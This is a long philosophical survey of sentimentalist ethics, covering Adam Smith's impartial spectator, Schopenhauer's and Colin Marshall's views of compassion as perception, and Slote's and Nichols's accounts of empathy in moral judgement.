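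The bystander can also judge the cyclist's own reaction. If she wants the careless driver dead, the bystander will not share that wish. Smith admires resentment that goes no further than the indignation an impartial spectator would feel. Frazer says that, on Smith's account, resentful people want the offender to see that he acted improperly, though they often pursue this by punishing him.

Another driver reads his phone on the same road and hits nobody. Frazer takes Smith to hold that this driver has acted improperly but has no demerit, because nobody has anything to resent. This describes well how people react, but it fits less well with Smith's definition of demerit, which depends on what a feeling aims at or tends to produce. Reading while driving tends to produce injuries whether or not a cyclist is there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads Smith as approving of judgement by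 intended effects rather than accidental ones. Smith calls the influence of luck an "irregularity" in people's sentiments and devotes several chapters to explaining it. Most likely, he thought both drivers equally blameworthy in principle, but also thought that almost nobody manages to feel this way.

### Hume's letter about sympathy with grief

Hume wrote to Smith on 28 July 1759, a few months after the book appeared, objecting to this account of approval. Smith had said that people are always pleased when they can sympathise with someone, but also that they sympathise with grief, which is painful to share. Hume thought Smith could not hold both. If all sympathy were agreeable, he remarked, a hospital would be a more entertaining place than a ball. Hume's own theory avoids the problem because approval there comes from sympathy with the pleasure that a good character brings to people.

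Smith replied in a note to the second edition (1761). A spectator who sympathises with a mourner has two feelings. The first is the grief he shares, which is painful. The second is approval, which arises when he notices that his feeling and the mourner's agree, and is "always agreeable and delightful". In a draft of the note, Smith compared approval to hearing two notes that are harsh separately but pleasant as a chord.

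Sayre-McCord calls the reply reasonable, and it does remove the contradiction. Muller (2016), in *Sympathy for Whom?*, finds four separate objections in Hume's letter and argues that Smith's system can answer them all. But the reply does not answer Hume's hospital example. Smith had claimed in his opening chapters that the pleasure of sympathising with an afflicted person "seems to do more than compensate" for the sorrow of it. If that were generally true, visitors should leave hospitals more cheerful than they arrived. Smith would do better to drop the claim, which his theory of approval does not require.

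Noticing agreement also probably isn't always pleasant. A juror can decide that a victim's fury is justified without feeling any delight. Smith's main text equates approval with observing the agreement, whereas his note equates it with an emotion that the observation causes. The main text's account is easier to defend, and it also fits the busy passer-by, who approves of the stranger's grief without having any shared feeling to enjoy.

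### The impartial spectator and conscience

According to Smith, people judge others before they judge themselves. When they find that others judge them too, they begin to wonder how their own conduct looks from outside. Smith calls this imagined view "the only looking-glass" in which people can examine their own behaviour. His editors D. D. Raphael and A. L. Macfie regard this as his main advance on Hutcheson and Hume, who also wrote about spectators but explained poorly how people judge themselves and acquire a sense of duty.

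At first the imagined onlookers are much like the real ones, but real onlookers often get things wrong. Smith says that a man praised for a rescue someone else carried out gets no satisfaction from the praise, because it belongs to the other person. Sayre-McCord reconstructs the rest of the argument as follows. People want to be praiseworthy as well as praised, and praise from ignorant or biased people does not satisfy that wish. Knowing that a well-informed and impartial spectator would approve does satisfy it, even if no such person exists. The feelings of this imagined spectator are therefore the standard of right conduct, and conscience is the habit of consulting them. Some later philosophers used a similar standard to define what moral judgements mean, a view now called ideal observer theory.

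Smith uses an imagined earthquake that swallows up the whole of China to show what conscience does. A humane European with no connection to the place hears the news. He says how sorry he is, reflects on how precarious human life is, perhaps wonders about the effect on trade, and goes back to his business. He sleeps soundly despite the deaths of a hundred million people he has never seen, though he would lie awake if he were going to lose his little finger the next day.

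Smith then asks whether this man would let the hundred million die to save his finger. The idea horrifies people, and Smith thinks hardly anyone would be wicked enough to do it. But since the man feels much more strongly about his finger than about China, something other than the strength of his sympathy must hold him back. Smith says it is conscience, because benevolence is too weak to restrain him. Through conscience, the man sees that he is only one person among many, and that anyone else would resent and despise him for putting his finger first.

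This is an odd thing to find in a theory of sympathy, and Smith even lists reason among the names for what restrains the man. His view is still sentimentalist, because conscience applies the standard of what a spectator would feel, which reason does not supply. The man obeys this standard because he wants to be someone whom such a spectator could respect. He doesn't need to feel the deaths of a hundred million people, which nobody could do. One may object that this makes him care too much about his own worth and not enough about the Chinese. Smith could answer that the spectator would despise him because the Chinese matter. But then they must matter because the spectator sympathizes with them, and an impartial spectator would have to feel much more for them than any European does.

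### Usefulness comes second

Hume held that many virtues please people because they are useful. Smith agrees that usefulness makes people like virtues better, but he denies that it is why they first approve of them. In his view, someone admires a friend's good judgement because he finds it right, and he finds it right because it agrees with his own. Its usefulness is "an after-thought". Smith complains that recent philosophers have looked only at the effects feelings tend to have, while in ordinary life people also consider what caused them. For example, people may think a man had too little provocation to justify his rage, whether or not the rage does any harm.

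Later in the book Smith adds that approval of a virtuous person does not feel like approval of a well-designed building. If people approved of virtue only for its usefulness, they would praise a man for the same reason that they praise a chest of drawers. Hume had already granted that a good house and a good character produce different feelings, but his only explanation was that human beings are made that way.

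A sentry who falls asleep at his post makes a better test. An army may have to execute him, because his carelessness could get everyone killed. Smith accepts that the execution may be necessary and even just, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he lets consequences override everything else when a society's survival is at stake. But a humane person finds the punishment terribly severe and has to make an effort to approve of it. He approves of a murderer's punishment without effort, because he already shares the resentment against the murderer. If people approved of punishments for their usefulness, the two cases should feel much more alike. Hume might reply that people approve of the sentry himself more than of the murderer, because one lapse is poor evidence of a bad character. This would explain some of the reluctance, but people would probably be reluctant to shoot even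 a sentry who had slept through every watch for a month.

Sayre-McCord gives a further reason why Smith could not treat usefulness as the basic standard. To add up the good an action does, one must know which pleasures are worth having. On Smith's view, a pleasure has value only if an impartial spectator would approve of it, so the spectator must judge before anyone can add up the good. Smith can then recommend an institution for its benefits, and he often does.

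### General rules

People find it hardest to consult the impartial spectator when it matters most. A man about to act is usually too excited to see himself as others would. Afterwards he is calmer, but he avoids looking closely at what he did because he doesn't want to think badly of himself. Smith calls this self-deceit and thinks it causes a large part of the disorder in human life.

Smith's remedy is general rules. People see someone commit a murder, feel horror, hear everyone around them express the same horror, and resolve never to do such a thing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these rules mainly forbid gross wrongs such as murder, rape and theft. Justice depends on the rules, and they allow people of no great virtue to behave decently. A furious man may feel sure that his enemy deserves to die, and if he asked himself what an impartial spectator thinks, he would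 imagine the spectator agreeing with him. But he made his rule against killing when he was calm and judging other people, so it can still stop him.

The rules thus record earlier feelings and have no authority apart from them. Following them does not make anyone fully virtuous. Someone who visits a sick friend only because a rule requires it will not behave quite as an affectionate friend would. Smith thinks that the best people come to share the impartial spectator's feelings and, within the limits set by justice, mostly do not need rules.

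### Whether the spectator only repeats what society thinks

People learn to see themselves through the eyes of those around them, and form their rules from reactions that those people share. The impartial spectator may therefore seem to be just public opinion. Sir Gilbert Elliot, a Scottish politician, seems to have raised this objection with Smith soon after the book came out. His letter is lost, but Smith's editors infer from Smith's reply that Elliot asked how conscience could ever be better than popular opinion if it reflects what society thinks.

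Smith revised the book to meet the objection. In the second edition he argued that an imagined spectator can know things that real ones don't. A man whom the whole town believes to be a thief may know that he took nothing, and he can imagine how someone with all the facts would see him. Smith still held that conscience gets most of its authority from public opinion, even though it "so often and so justly reverses" public opinion's decisions. By the sixth edition, published in 1790 shortly before he died, he trusted public opinion less. He deleted that remark and wrote instead that the authority of public opinion and that of conscience rest on principles that are "in reality different and distinct". The first rests on the desire for praise, and the second on the desire to deserve it.

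The sixth edition also contains a new chapter on how admiration for the rich corrupts moral feeling. Smith had earlier described this admiration without complaint, as a natural result of sympathy that helps to keep society stable. He now adds that wealth and power do not deserve the respect they receive, and that people easily mistake this respect for the respect they owe to wisdom and virtue. As an example, he describes how courtiers mocked the old Duke of Sully's unfashionable clothes when he came to advise Louis XIII.

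So Smith could criticise his own society, and his theory explains how. The courtiers are vain and have an interest in pleasing the king, so an impartial spectator would not share their amusement. Both the suspected thief and Sully face people who lack information or have something to gain. It is much harder to see how the spectator could correct a prejudice that well-informed and disinterested people share. A person who wants to deserve praise still has to work out what deserves it by imagining what the spectator would feel, and he does so with feelings he acquired in his own society.

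Smith himself discusses a prejudice of this sort. The ancient Greeks allowed parents to abandon unwanted babies to die, and he notes with dismay that even Plato and Aristotle accepted it. He blames custom but argues, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that custom can never distort the general character of a people's conduct in this way, because no society could survive it. This argument gives some assurance that no society will approve of murder in general, but not that none will approve of abandoning babies, since Athens did so and survived very well. An impartial and well-informed Athenian would have told a father who abandoned his baby that he was doing nothing wrong.

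Smith's account of sympathy gives him a better answer than his remarks on custom do. A spectator can feel for a being that cannot complain, as people do for the madman and the dead. An Athenian who really imagined the child's situation might have felt something on its behalf, whatever his neighbours thought. Smith's theory therefore gives the Athenian a way to discover the mistake, though he may not use it, and custom may already have dulled what he would feel.

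Asking whether the spectator's own standard deserves approval might not catch such mistakes. Sayre-McCord points out that, on Smith's account, approving of a feeling means noticing that one would feel the same, so the spectator will always approve of its own feelings. He suggests asking instead whether an impartial spectator would approve of people's using its reactions as their moral standard, a test it could fail. This is a better test, but a spectator with Athenian feelings about infants might well pass it too.

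Sophie de Grouchy, who published a French translation of Smith's book in 1798, added her *Letters on Sympathy*, in which she tried to explain the origin of sympathy, whose existence Smith had taken for granted. She starts from bodily pain, which Smith had thought people sympathize with less readily than grief or disappointment. On her account, a wound hurts in one place but also produces a general distress throughout the body, and seeing or remembering pain can bring back that distress without the local hurt. Infants begin to notice other people's feelings because they depend on their caregivers, and reflection later extends this concern to strangers. She also thinks that great inequality weakens sympathy, since the rich find it hard to imagine suffering as the poor do. A society that wants better moral judges should therefore, in her view, reduce the distance between its classes and teach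 its children to attend to suffering.

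## Compassion as perception of another's pain and pleasure

Smith thought that we cannot perceive the pain of a brother on the rack and can only imagine it. The German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer (1788–1860) held instead that a compassionate person is directly aware of another's suffering, and that a callous person is wrong about what the world is like.

Schopenhauer argued in *The Basis of Morality* that only compassion, which aims at another person's well-being, gives an action moral worth. He entered the essay for a prize, which the Danish Royal Society of Sciences declined to give him in January 1840. He thought people mostly act from egoism, which aims at their own well-being, and sometimes from malice, which aims at another person's suffering. Hassan notes in *Virtue & The Problem of Egoism in Schopenhauer's Moral Philosophy* that Schopenhauer agreed with Kant, whom he otherwise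 opposed, that self-interested actions have no moral worth. On this view, a rich man's donation to a hospital has no moral worth if he makes it so that the hospital will carry his name, even if the hospital cures many patients.

Schopenhauer found compassion puzzling. A woman with a toothache goes to the dentist because she feels the pain. Her neighbour's toothache could move her as directly only if she somehow felt that too, yet she is not her neighbour. Schopenhauer rejected the suggestion that she briefly imagines the pain to be hers. He held that she knows all along that her neighbour is the one suffering, and that she feels the pain as his.

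His solution starts from Kant's view that space and time belong to the way minds perceive things and not to things in themselves. Schopenhauer thought that individuals can be separate only in space and time, so he concluded that reality in itself contains no separate individuals. On this view, the woman and her neighbour are ultimately the same being, and she recognizes this in feeling compassion. Marshall (2017), in *Schopenhauer and Non-Cognitivist Moral Realism*, argues that this is enough to make Schopenhauer a moral realist, because moral worth belongs to compassionate actions and compassion comes from an insight into reality that egoists lack.

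Few philosophers accept Schopenhauer's metaphysics. It also implies that when a man feels compassion for a hungry squirrel, he is wrong to see it as a separate animal. Sandra Shapshay objects to this reading of Schopenhauer on the grounds that compassion requires some distinction between the two. This seems right, since a man who took the squirrel's hunger for his own would feed himself instead of the squirrel. Marshall (2021), in *Schopenhauer on the Content of Compassion*, defends the reading with a more refined account of the unity, but he doesn't rely on that unity in his own moral theory.

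### Locke's manna and the father's delight

Colin Marshall once got his neck caught in the doors of a New York subway car. Some passengers stared, while others jumped up to force the doors open. A sadist in the car might have enjoyed the sight and thought the helpers were dupes. In *Compassionate Moral Realism* (2018), Marshall argues that the helpers got something right that the sadist missed. He desperately wanted to be free, and the helpers' desire matched his.

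Marshall uses "compassion" to mean being pained by another's pain, or pleased by another's pleasure, and being moved accordingly. It therefore combines affective empathy with empathic concern. Bollen and Marshall (2024), in *Empathy vs. Compassion*, add that the feeling must match the other person's. If a woman is pained to see a stranger crying, but the stranger is crying for joy, she does not feel compassion in this sense, though she may have every reason to think she does. Unlike Smith's sympathy, compassion does not require imagining oneself in the other person's place. A woman can be pained by someone's disappointment even if she is sure that she wouldn't have minded it herself.

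Marshall models his account of compassion on the theory of perception that John Locke published in 1690. Locke thought that our ideas of shape and motion, which he called primary qualities, resemble those qualities in the things that cause them, and represent things as they are in themselves. When someone sees a round piece of manna, the roundness in their mind is like the roundness in the manna. But the sweetness they taste when they eat it is unlike anything in the manna, which merely has the power to produce that taste.

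In *Lockean Empathy* (2016), Marshall argues that Locke could have treated empathy as showing us something outside our own minds as it really is. Locke mentions a father who delights in his children's happiness. Their pleasure helps to cause his and resembles it, so his delight shows him their pleasure as it really is.

For the parallel to hold, pleasure and pain must be primary qualities of minds. Locke said a body keeps its primary qualities through every change. For example, when a grain of wheat is divided, each half still has a shape. These qualities are in the body whether or not anyone perceives them, they are more than powers to affect other things, and true explanations of our perceptions must mention them. Marshall thinks pleasure and pain meet these conditions. Locke ascribed one or the other to every mind, including God's. He also thought uneasiness is what moves people to act,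 so a full explanation of why we see someone painting a wall would have to mention the painter's uneasiness.

An onlooker's distress is only roughly like the sufferer's pain, but Locke did not require an exact likeness even for shape, since he thought bodies have much finer structures than we see. Empathy can also depend on background knowledge and still be perception. Locke held that the eye receives only a flat, shaded disc from a globe, and that habit turns this into the perception of a sphere.

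The best-known objection to Locke does not apply to empathy. George Berkeley argued that an idea can resemble only another idea, so an idea of roundness cannot resemble anything in a lump of manna. But in Locke's system another person's pain is itself an idea, so an idea of it can resemble it. If Berkeley was right, his children's happiness may be the only thing the father perceives as it is.

### A wombat and three onlookers

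In the book, Marshall develops the thought without relying on Locke's theory. A person is *in touch* with a property of an object when:

1. the object has the property; and
2. the person has a representation of the object that (a) presents the object in experience, as seeing does, and (b) reveals the property.

Suppose roses really are red. A colour-blind woman looking at a red rose is not in touch with its redness, because her experience does not reveal redness. Now suppose she sees colour only on the tip of her own nose, which happens to be exactly the same shade of red as the rose. Her experience reveals that shade and presents the rose, but it does not present the rose as red, so she is still not in touch with the rose's redness.

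Marshall then describes some people who come across a wombat with its leg in a steel trap. The sight pains Rahman, who wants to help. Rupert watches with cool curiosity. He may know as many facts about the injury as Rahman does, but his experience does not reveal the wombat's pain. Ruphurt feels excruciating pain in his own leg, as if it were in the trap, though he knows his leg is fine. His experience reveals pain in his own leg, not in the wombat's, and Marshall compares him to the woman with the red nose.

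Marshall explains how Rahman's distress can reveal the wombat's pain by borrowing a theory on which pain has the content of a command. The wombat's pain amounts to "change this state in your foot", and Rahman's distress amounts to "change that state in that foot", where both refer to the same foot. Anyone in touch with the wombat's pain must therefore feel some motivation to end it. Someone who is moved only to look away is not in touch with it, because his distress is a command to change something in himself.

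Marshall calls people well-functioning if they act on their felt motives in proportion to the motives' strength. A well-functioning person who is in touch with the wombat's pain will try to free it, unless a stronger motive prevents it. So among well-functioning people, only the compassionate can be in touch with the suffering of others. Marshall also holds that being in touch is an epistemic good, a way of getting reality right, and that no amount of other knowledge makes up for its absence. This is his answer to why anyone should be moral.

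### From being in touch to objective badness

Marshall has not yet said whether the wombat's pain is bad. He adds a principle, which he regards as a conceptual truth: a thing is objectively bad if everybody in touch with it would be averse to it. Some pains meet this condition, so they are objectively bad.

Marshall uses raw kale to explain what he means by "objectively." Nothing about the kale makes enjoying it more accurate than disliking it. But if the kale is at room temperature, someone who thinks it is hotter than the room is mistaken. He thinks pain resembles temperature in this respect, because it sets a standard for how others should react to it.

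Marshall's view is a form of moral realism. It holds that some moral claims are literally true, that some moral facts do not depend on what anyone thinks or approves of, and that cruel people fail to grasp something that good people grasp. Hume denied that a passion represents anything, so he could not say that the sadist's pleasure misses something. He also took vice to depend on spectators' disapproval. If everyone became a contented sadist, Marshall could say that the wombat's pain was as bad as ever, because the sadists would be out of touch with it and anyone in touch with it would still be averse to it.

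The principle may get its result too easily. Being in touch with pain already includes being averse to it, so it is unsurprising that everyone in touch with it is averse. It seems possible to grant this and still ask whether pain is bad. Marshall replies that conceptual truths need not be obvious. That is fair, but a sceptic could accept everything he says about wombats and commands and still refuse to call the result "badness". A parallel principle would also make a torturer's pleasure objectively good, since anyone in touch with it would be pleased. Marshall could perhaps accept this and say that the victim's pain matters far more.

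He does not claim that moral judgement requires compassion. He thinks a cold sociopath could know every moral truth an exam could test, but would still be out of touch. He extends the theory to wrongness with a version of ideal observer theory, in which the ideal agent is fully in touch with others. He also allows that morality may have other grounds, which might explain why people admire someone who never breaks a promise.

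### Indifference as ignorance

Atiq (2025), in *Knowledge by acquaintance & impartial virtue*, makes a related argument from Bertrand Russell's idea of knowledge by acquaintance. Someone with a headache knows it by feeling it, which differs from knowing truths about it. Atiq argues that indifferent people lack this kind of knowledge of other people's suffering.

Atiq takes suffering to consist of a pain and a felt aversion to that pain. He thinks that if Anna could be directly aware of the very pain and aversion that Ben feels, the aversion would not feel to her like Ben's. Here he follows Hume, who looked inside himself and found particular feelings but never a self that had them. Anna would therefore simply feel averse to the pain and want it to stop. If so, nobody could know another's suffering in this way without feeling averse to it.

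However, probably nobody has this perception of another's pain. Atiq and Duncan's *I Feel Your Pain* distinguishes sharing the very same pain as someone else from having a pain of the same type. Ordinary empathy gives people at most a pain of the same type, and usually one that is only partly similar. Kind and callous people are therefore equally ignorant in Atiq's sense.

Atiq discusses a possible exception, the conjoined twins Krista and Tatiana, whose brains are joined by a band of tissue. After a fall from a sledge, Krista reported that she felt her sister's pain but that it didn't hurt her. Taken at face value, her report is a counterexample to Atiq's claim. But their mother says that both girls eventually cried, and Krista agreed that she was crying because her sister was hurt. Atiq suspects that the connection carried only part of the feeling, though he says he isn't sure what to make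 of the case.

Atiq distinguishes kind people from callous ones by their intellectual courage, the willingness to hold on to knowledge that is hard to bear. When a person feels distress at another's suffering, it seems to her that she is aware of that suffering. If she takes a pill to stop the distress, she behaves like someone who avoids the doctor for fear of the diagnosis. Relieving the suffering also ends her distress, but she doesn't have to avoid knowing about the suffering to do it.

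Atiq is right that turning away from suffering can be cowardly, but the courage to face it need not lead to helping. A war photographer may look steadily at suffering for years, feel it keenly and keep taking pictures instead of helping. This seems to disprove Atiq's claim that helping is the only psychologically feasible way to keep facing suffering. His argument about Anna fits the example better, because it claims only that she would feel some motivation, as the photographer presumably does.

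### Why being in touch would be worth anything

Marshall supports the value of being in touch by describing cases like that of Leila, a blind woman. In one version she knows the layout of a studio thoroughly and can imagine it accurately. In another she has learned to perceive it by echolocation, much as a bat does. Marshall would rather be the second Leila, even if he wanted only to grasp the world around him.

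Not everyone will share this preference, and it needs an explanation. The value of being in touch is not supposed to lie in the beliefs it supports, since the first Leila already has those. Someone who has had toothache can still think about it after it has gone, so the value does not seem to lie in being able to form certain thoughts either. Atiq makes this point against Marshall. Once the compassionate person has learned what pain is like, it is unclear what she loses by walking away.

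Some epistemic goods also seem hardly worth having. A person would have little reason to want a faculty that made him vividly aware of every blade of grass on his lawn, even though it would put him in touch with a great deal. Suffering matters more than grass, but if that is because suffering matters morally, then Marshall has assumed that morality matters in order to explain why anyone should be moral.

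Marshall's best reply uses Berkeley's point. If nothing outside the mind matches the colours or even the shapes we perceive, then other creatures' feelings and desires may be the only things anyone can be in touch with. Someone out of touch with them would then have no such contact with the world at all. This gives a non-moral reason to value compassion, though it depends on a disputed view of ordinary perception. Marshall concedes that his argument will not move people who don't care about being in touch, just as no argument from happiness could move people who don't care about happiness. His stated aim is to show that moral people are not dupes, and the value of being in touch need not be enormous for that. But it would have to be very great to justify large sacrifices, and he gives no way of measuring it.

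### Ruphurt's leg

Marshall admits that Ruphurt's pain resembles the wombat's more fully than Rahman's does. But Ruphurt has no motive to help the wombat, so if he grasps its pain as well as Rahman does, grasping it does not require compassion.

The trouble comes from the theory of commands, because a command such as "Salute the general!" is neither accurate nor inaccurate. It is therefore unclear how a state with the content of a command could represent reality accurately. Marshall answers that such a command can be accurate as part of a description, such as "to heed the demands of the wombat's pain, you must get rid of that state". But if Rahman's distress needs a belief of this kind to connect it with the wombat, Ruphurt can also have a belief, such as "This is what it is like for the wombat."

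The case of the red nose suggests a reply. If the woman thinks "the rose is the colour of my nose", she learns something true, but she still doesn't see the rose as red. In the same way, Ruphurt only thinks of the wombat as being in pain, whereas Rahman's distress is about the wombat from the start. This reply works only if Rahman's distress matches the wombat's pain without relying on a belief. Marshall could say they match because both states aim at freeing the same leg. But a ranger who earns a fee for each animal she releases has the same aim, and wanting the money doesn't make her aware of anyone's pain.

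So the feeling must also be painful, and Ruphurt's is more painful than Rahman's. Ruphurt probably grasps how the pain feels, which Rahman misses, while Rahman grasps the need to end it, which Ruphurt misses. Rupert would still miss both, which supports the claim that indifference is a failure to grasp reality. The claim that only compassion remedies this failure is harder to defend.

### Many sufferers, and a drug

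Because moral decisions usually affect more than one creature, Marshall introduces *long-range compassion*, which can extend to many creatures at once and to past, future and merely possible feelings. He compares it to zooming out. If two people know of a mild headache and a severe one, and only one of them prefers to relieve the severe one, she is better in touch with the two headaches together. Her feelings can be fainter than the headaches, as long as their relative strengths match. Marshall uses this to explain why compassion does not require helping a sadist, because the sadist's wishes are only one part of what a wider view includes. Compassion for everyone would be a God-like attitude, and people can have it only to some degree.

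It is hard to conceive of even an ideal mind having thousands of feelings at once, each revealing the state of a different creature. A government minister choosing between a hospital and a flood barrier certainly has no such mind. Since she cannot be in touch with everyone her decision affects, the prospect of it gives her no reason to choose well. Marshall can reply that a general feeling may still be accurate, just as a view from a hill shows a valley truly without the detail. But a valley seen from a hill still looks like a valley, whereas a faint unease about ten thousand flooded families may not feel like anything they are going through. The minister could get the proportions right more easily by counting the people affected.

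Another objection involves a hypothetical drug, the Intention-Stopper, which leaves compassion intact but prevents people from acting on it. A selfish man could take it before visiting a disaster area, so that he would be in touch with the victims' suffering but still keep his money. Marshall's argument does not apply to him, because the drug stops him from being well-functioning. Marshall therefore has to explain why the man should want to be well-functioning. He will want to help the victims once he is among them, but he has no such desire when he decides to take the drug. Many philosophers also doubt that anyone has a reason to seek coherence between feelings and actions for its own sake.

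Marshall has no good answer to this that does not appeal to morality. But the drugged man is not indifferent, so one can still hold that indifference is a failure to grasp reality. His case also fits Atiq's theory, since Atiq claims only that knowledge of another's suffering would bring a felt aversion, and grants that a person might not act on it. The case does, however, undercut the promised reason for acting morally.

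### Felt and observed pain in the brain

Marshall cited brain-imaging studies in which some of the same regions were active when people felt pain and when they watched others in pain. This is weak evidence that the two experiences resemble each other, because one region can do many different things, and the shared activity may reflect the attention that any kind of pain attracts.

Anjali Krishnan and colleagues (2016), in *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns*, compared felt and observed pain by scanning people who were receiving painful heat or looking at pictures of hands and feet in painful situations. They looked for patterns of activity across the brain that tracked the intensity of each kind of pain. Each pattern distinguished high from low pain of its own kind without error in people whose scans had not been used to find it, but did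 no better than chance with the other kind. The pattern for observed pain involved circuits that people use to think about other minds.

Feng Zhou and colleagues reached a different result in *Empathic pain evoked by sensory and emotional-communicative cues share common and process-specific neural representations* (2020). They showed people pictures of limbs undergoing painful treatment and faces expressing pain, and derived patterns of brain activity that tracked the observed pain. These patterns also predicted the pain that people felt from heat, and did not respond in the same way to other upsetting and arousing pictures. It therefore remains unsettled how much circuitry observed and felt pain share.

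Marshall could accept either result. Rahman feels nothing in his own leg, and much of his brain activity should therefore differ from that of someone in a trap. Only the unpleasantness and the urge to end it have to match, and different circuits could perhaps produce these, just as a spoken and a written order can have the same content.

Evidence about how helpers feel is a bigger problem for Marshall. Studies by several teams, including *Empathic Care and Distress* (Yoni Ashar and colleagues, 2017), suggest that the feelings that lead people to relieve suffering are often slightly pleasant. A woman who frees the wombat feeling warmth and tenderness is not pained by its pain, so she does not feel compassion in Marshall's sense and is not in touch with its suffering. Most people would think she is as good as Rahman. Marshall grants that people without compassion need not be bad, and that they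 may do the most good in situations so horrific that compassion would overwhelm anyone who felt it. But if the woman is as good as Rahman without perceiving the wombat's pain, then perceiving it cannot be what makes him good.

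## Later sentimentalists on how much empathy explains

Marshall used empathy to explain what good people get right about the world. Most other present-day sentimentalists ask how much empathy contributes to moral judgement, and their answers range from almost everything to almost nothing.

In *Empathy, Emotion Regulation, and Moral Judgment*, Kauppinen (2013) describes a beggar sitting on the street with everything he owns. A man in a fine suit approaches, and the beggar politely asks him for a coin to buy a cup of coffee. "Not for you, my friend," the man says, and brushes past. A woman waiting for a bus sees this and thinks the rich man acted wrongly.

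Suppose a woman judges that a rich man was wrong to refuse a beggar. Michael Slote thinks she feels the rich man's coldness herself, through empathy. Shaun Nichols thinks she is applying a rule against such refusals, which she regards as moral because they would upset her even without the rule. Jesse Prinz thinks she is angry with the man and need not have shared any of the beggar's feelings. Antti Kauppinen thinks her judgement originates in resentment felt on behalf of people like the beggar and corrected for bias.

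### Slote: warmth and chill

Pauer-Studer (2015), in *Moral Sentimentalism and the Normativity of Empathy*, traces Slote's theory to a problem Slote finds in Hume. If people disapproved of whatever caused a pain they shared, they would disapprove of floods and falling boulders. Slote avoids this by having the onlooker empathise with the person who acts. Someone who stops to buy the beggar a coffee feels warmly towards him. The woman at the bus stop picks up this warmth and feels warmly towards the giver, and for Slote that feeling is moral approval. When she picks up the rich man's coldness towards the beggar, the cold feeling she has is moral disapproval.

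Pauer-Studer replies that a theory can simply reserve blame for agents, though a sentimentalist would still want to explain why people blame only agents. Slote's version has another advantage. Hume had to count Cleanthes's wit as a virtue alongside his kindness, because both please people. Slote can deny that wit is a moral virtue, because being witty involves no warmth towards others.

It isn't obvious why the woman's warmth should be directed at the giver. He feels warmly towards the beggar, so someone who shares his feeling should feel warmly towards the beggar too. Slote answers that a shared feeling is directed at whatever caused it. Kauppinen (2016), in *Empathy and Moral Judgment*, objects that sharing a friend's anger at someone called Eilis would then make a person angry with the friend.

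Disapproval also often feels hot. Frazer cites the philosopher Angela Smith, who says deliberate cruelty makes her seethe. When people speak of "the chill of disapproval", they usually mean how it feels when others disapprove of them. Frazer adds that half of the top ten Google results for the phrase referred to Slote's own work. A chill might also have the wrong effect. The woman may want to tell the rich man what she thinks of him, but Kauppinen remarks that someone who merely felt chilled could think about something warmer.

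In *Against Empathy*, Prinz (2011) takes Slote to mean that people disapprove when they feel a lack of empathy with the wrongdoer. He objects that people constantly fail to empathise with those whose tastes differ from theirs, yet don't blame them for it. He adds that people can condemn someone they empathise with. His example is a recovering paedophile who understands another paedophile's desires from the inside and harshly condemns what he does. Watson, in *Comments on Michael Slote's moral sentimentalism*, also argues that people can empathise with someone and judge her action wrong.

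Slote can deal with the case of tastes. On his view, the onlooker catches the other person's coldness, rather than just failing to share a feeling, and that coldness clashes with her own general warmth towards people. A man who likes terrible music isn't cold towards anybody, so the onlooker has no coldness to catch. But the rich man's coldness may be mostly an absence of feeling. He may be cheerful and thinking about something else, and someone who really shared his state of mind would be cheerful too.

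In *Reply to Noddings, Cottingham, Driver, and Baier*, Slote (2010) considers a harder case, a rapist who enjoys what he does. Slote says a normal person might share the pleasure for a moment, but the cold-heartedness behind it would chill her. This is plausible, but the chill then seems to be her reaction to the rapist rather than a feeling she shares with him. If so, empathy with him doesn't explain her disapproval.

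The woman would probably also approve of a passer-by who felt nothing for the beggar and gave him a coin because he thought he ought to. Slote replies that people can act kindly without feeling warm at the time, although he thinks that genuine altruism depends on having developed empathy. A tired nurse who gets up for a patient and feels nothing may still be acting from a concern she developed through empathy. This reply accounts for kind people who temporarily feel nothing, but not for someone who has never had much empathy and gives purely from duty, and it seems quite possible to approve of him.

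Empathy can also lead people to act wrongly. Kauppinen imagines a mother who feels so strongly for her daughter that she gets her into college at the expense of other people's children. Slote's answer relies on his view that an action is wrong if and only if it shows a lack of *fully developed* empathic concern for others. The mother's concern stops at her own family. Slote thinks the remedy is more empathy, through an education that makes people sensitive to lives outside their immediate surroundings. He still expects even well-educated people to prefer their own.

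The theory now depends on what "fully developed" means. If it means as much empathy as a mature person normally has, the mother may still favour her daughter, and it is unclear how much elbowing the theory allows. If it means whatever degree of empathy leads people to act rightly, the theory assumes the standard it was supposed to supply. Pauer-Studer makes the related argument that empathy cannot itself be the test of whether an empathic response is apt.

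Slote once argued that soldiers have a stronger obligation not to kill civilians face to face than from the air, because the face-to-face killer shows a greater lack of empathy. Kauppinen compares a renegade soldier who shoots an Afghan family to relieve his frustration with a renegade drone operator in Miami who kills such a family for the same reason, knowing they are at home. Kauppinen finds it close to absurd that the family should have a weaker claim not to be killed by missile than not to be shot. By then Slote had already backed away from his own view, saying he no longer knew what to say about killing in wartime.

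### Nichols: rules with feeling behind them

Nichols's account in *Sentimental Rules* (2004) doesn't require the rich man to feel anything in particular. The woman at the bus stop has learned many rules. She would drop some of them, such as a rule against odd socks at work, as soon as her employer did. She thinks others hold everywhere, whatever any authority says, and that breaking them is more serious. Psychologists call this the moral/conventional distinction, and many studies have found that children make it from about age two or three. Nichols wants to explain it without assuming that anyone is born with a moral sense.

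Nichols supposes that people have what he calls a Concern Mechanism. When they believe that someone is suffering, it makes them feel concern for that person or distress of their own, some of it caught by contagion. He thinks the rules people regard as moral are those against acts that already upset them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such rules "affect-backed".

Suppose the woman accepts a rule that people should help those in need when they can easily do so. The rich man broke it, so she judges that he acted wrongly. A needy man's humiliation would upset her with or without the rule, so she would condemn the refusal even if the city council announced that passers-by may treat beggars as they like. She can reach this verdict even when she is thinking about her bus and feels nothing.

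Without such a rule, the scene might still upset her. But a downpour that soaked the beggar's blankets would upset her too, and she doesn't think rain acts wrongly. Nichols can therefore explain why nobody condemns a boulder by pointing out that it cannot break a rule, and he needn't mention warmth or coldness. The example of the rain also suggests that his theory needs the rules. The psychologist R. J. R. Blair thinks it could do without them, and Nichols defends the theory against him in *Sentiment, intention, and disagreement*.

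Empathy plays a fairly modest part in setting some rules apart from mere convention, since contagious distress is only one of the feelings that can do this. Many people think it wrong to spit into a glass before drinking from it, even if their host allows it. Their disgust would explain this judgment even if no one suffers.

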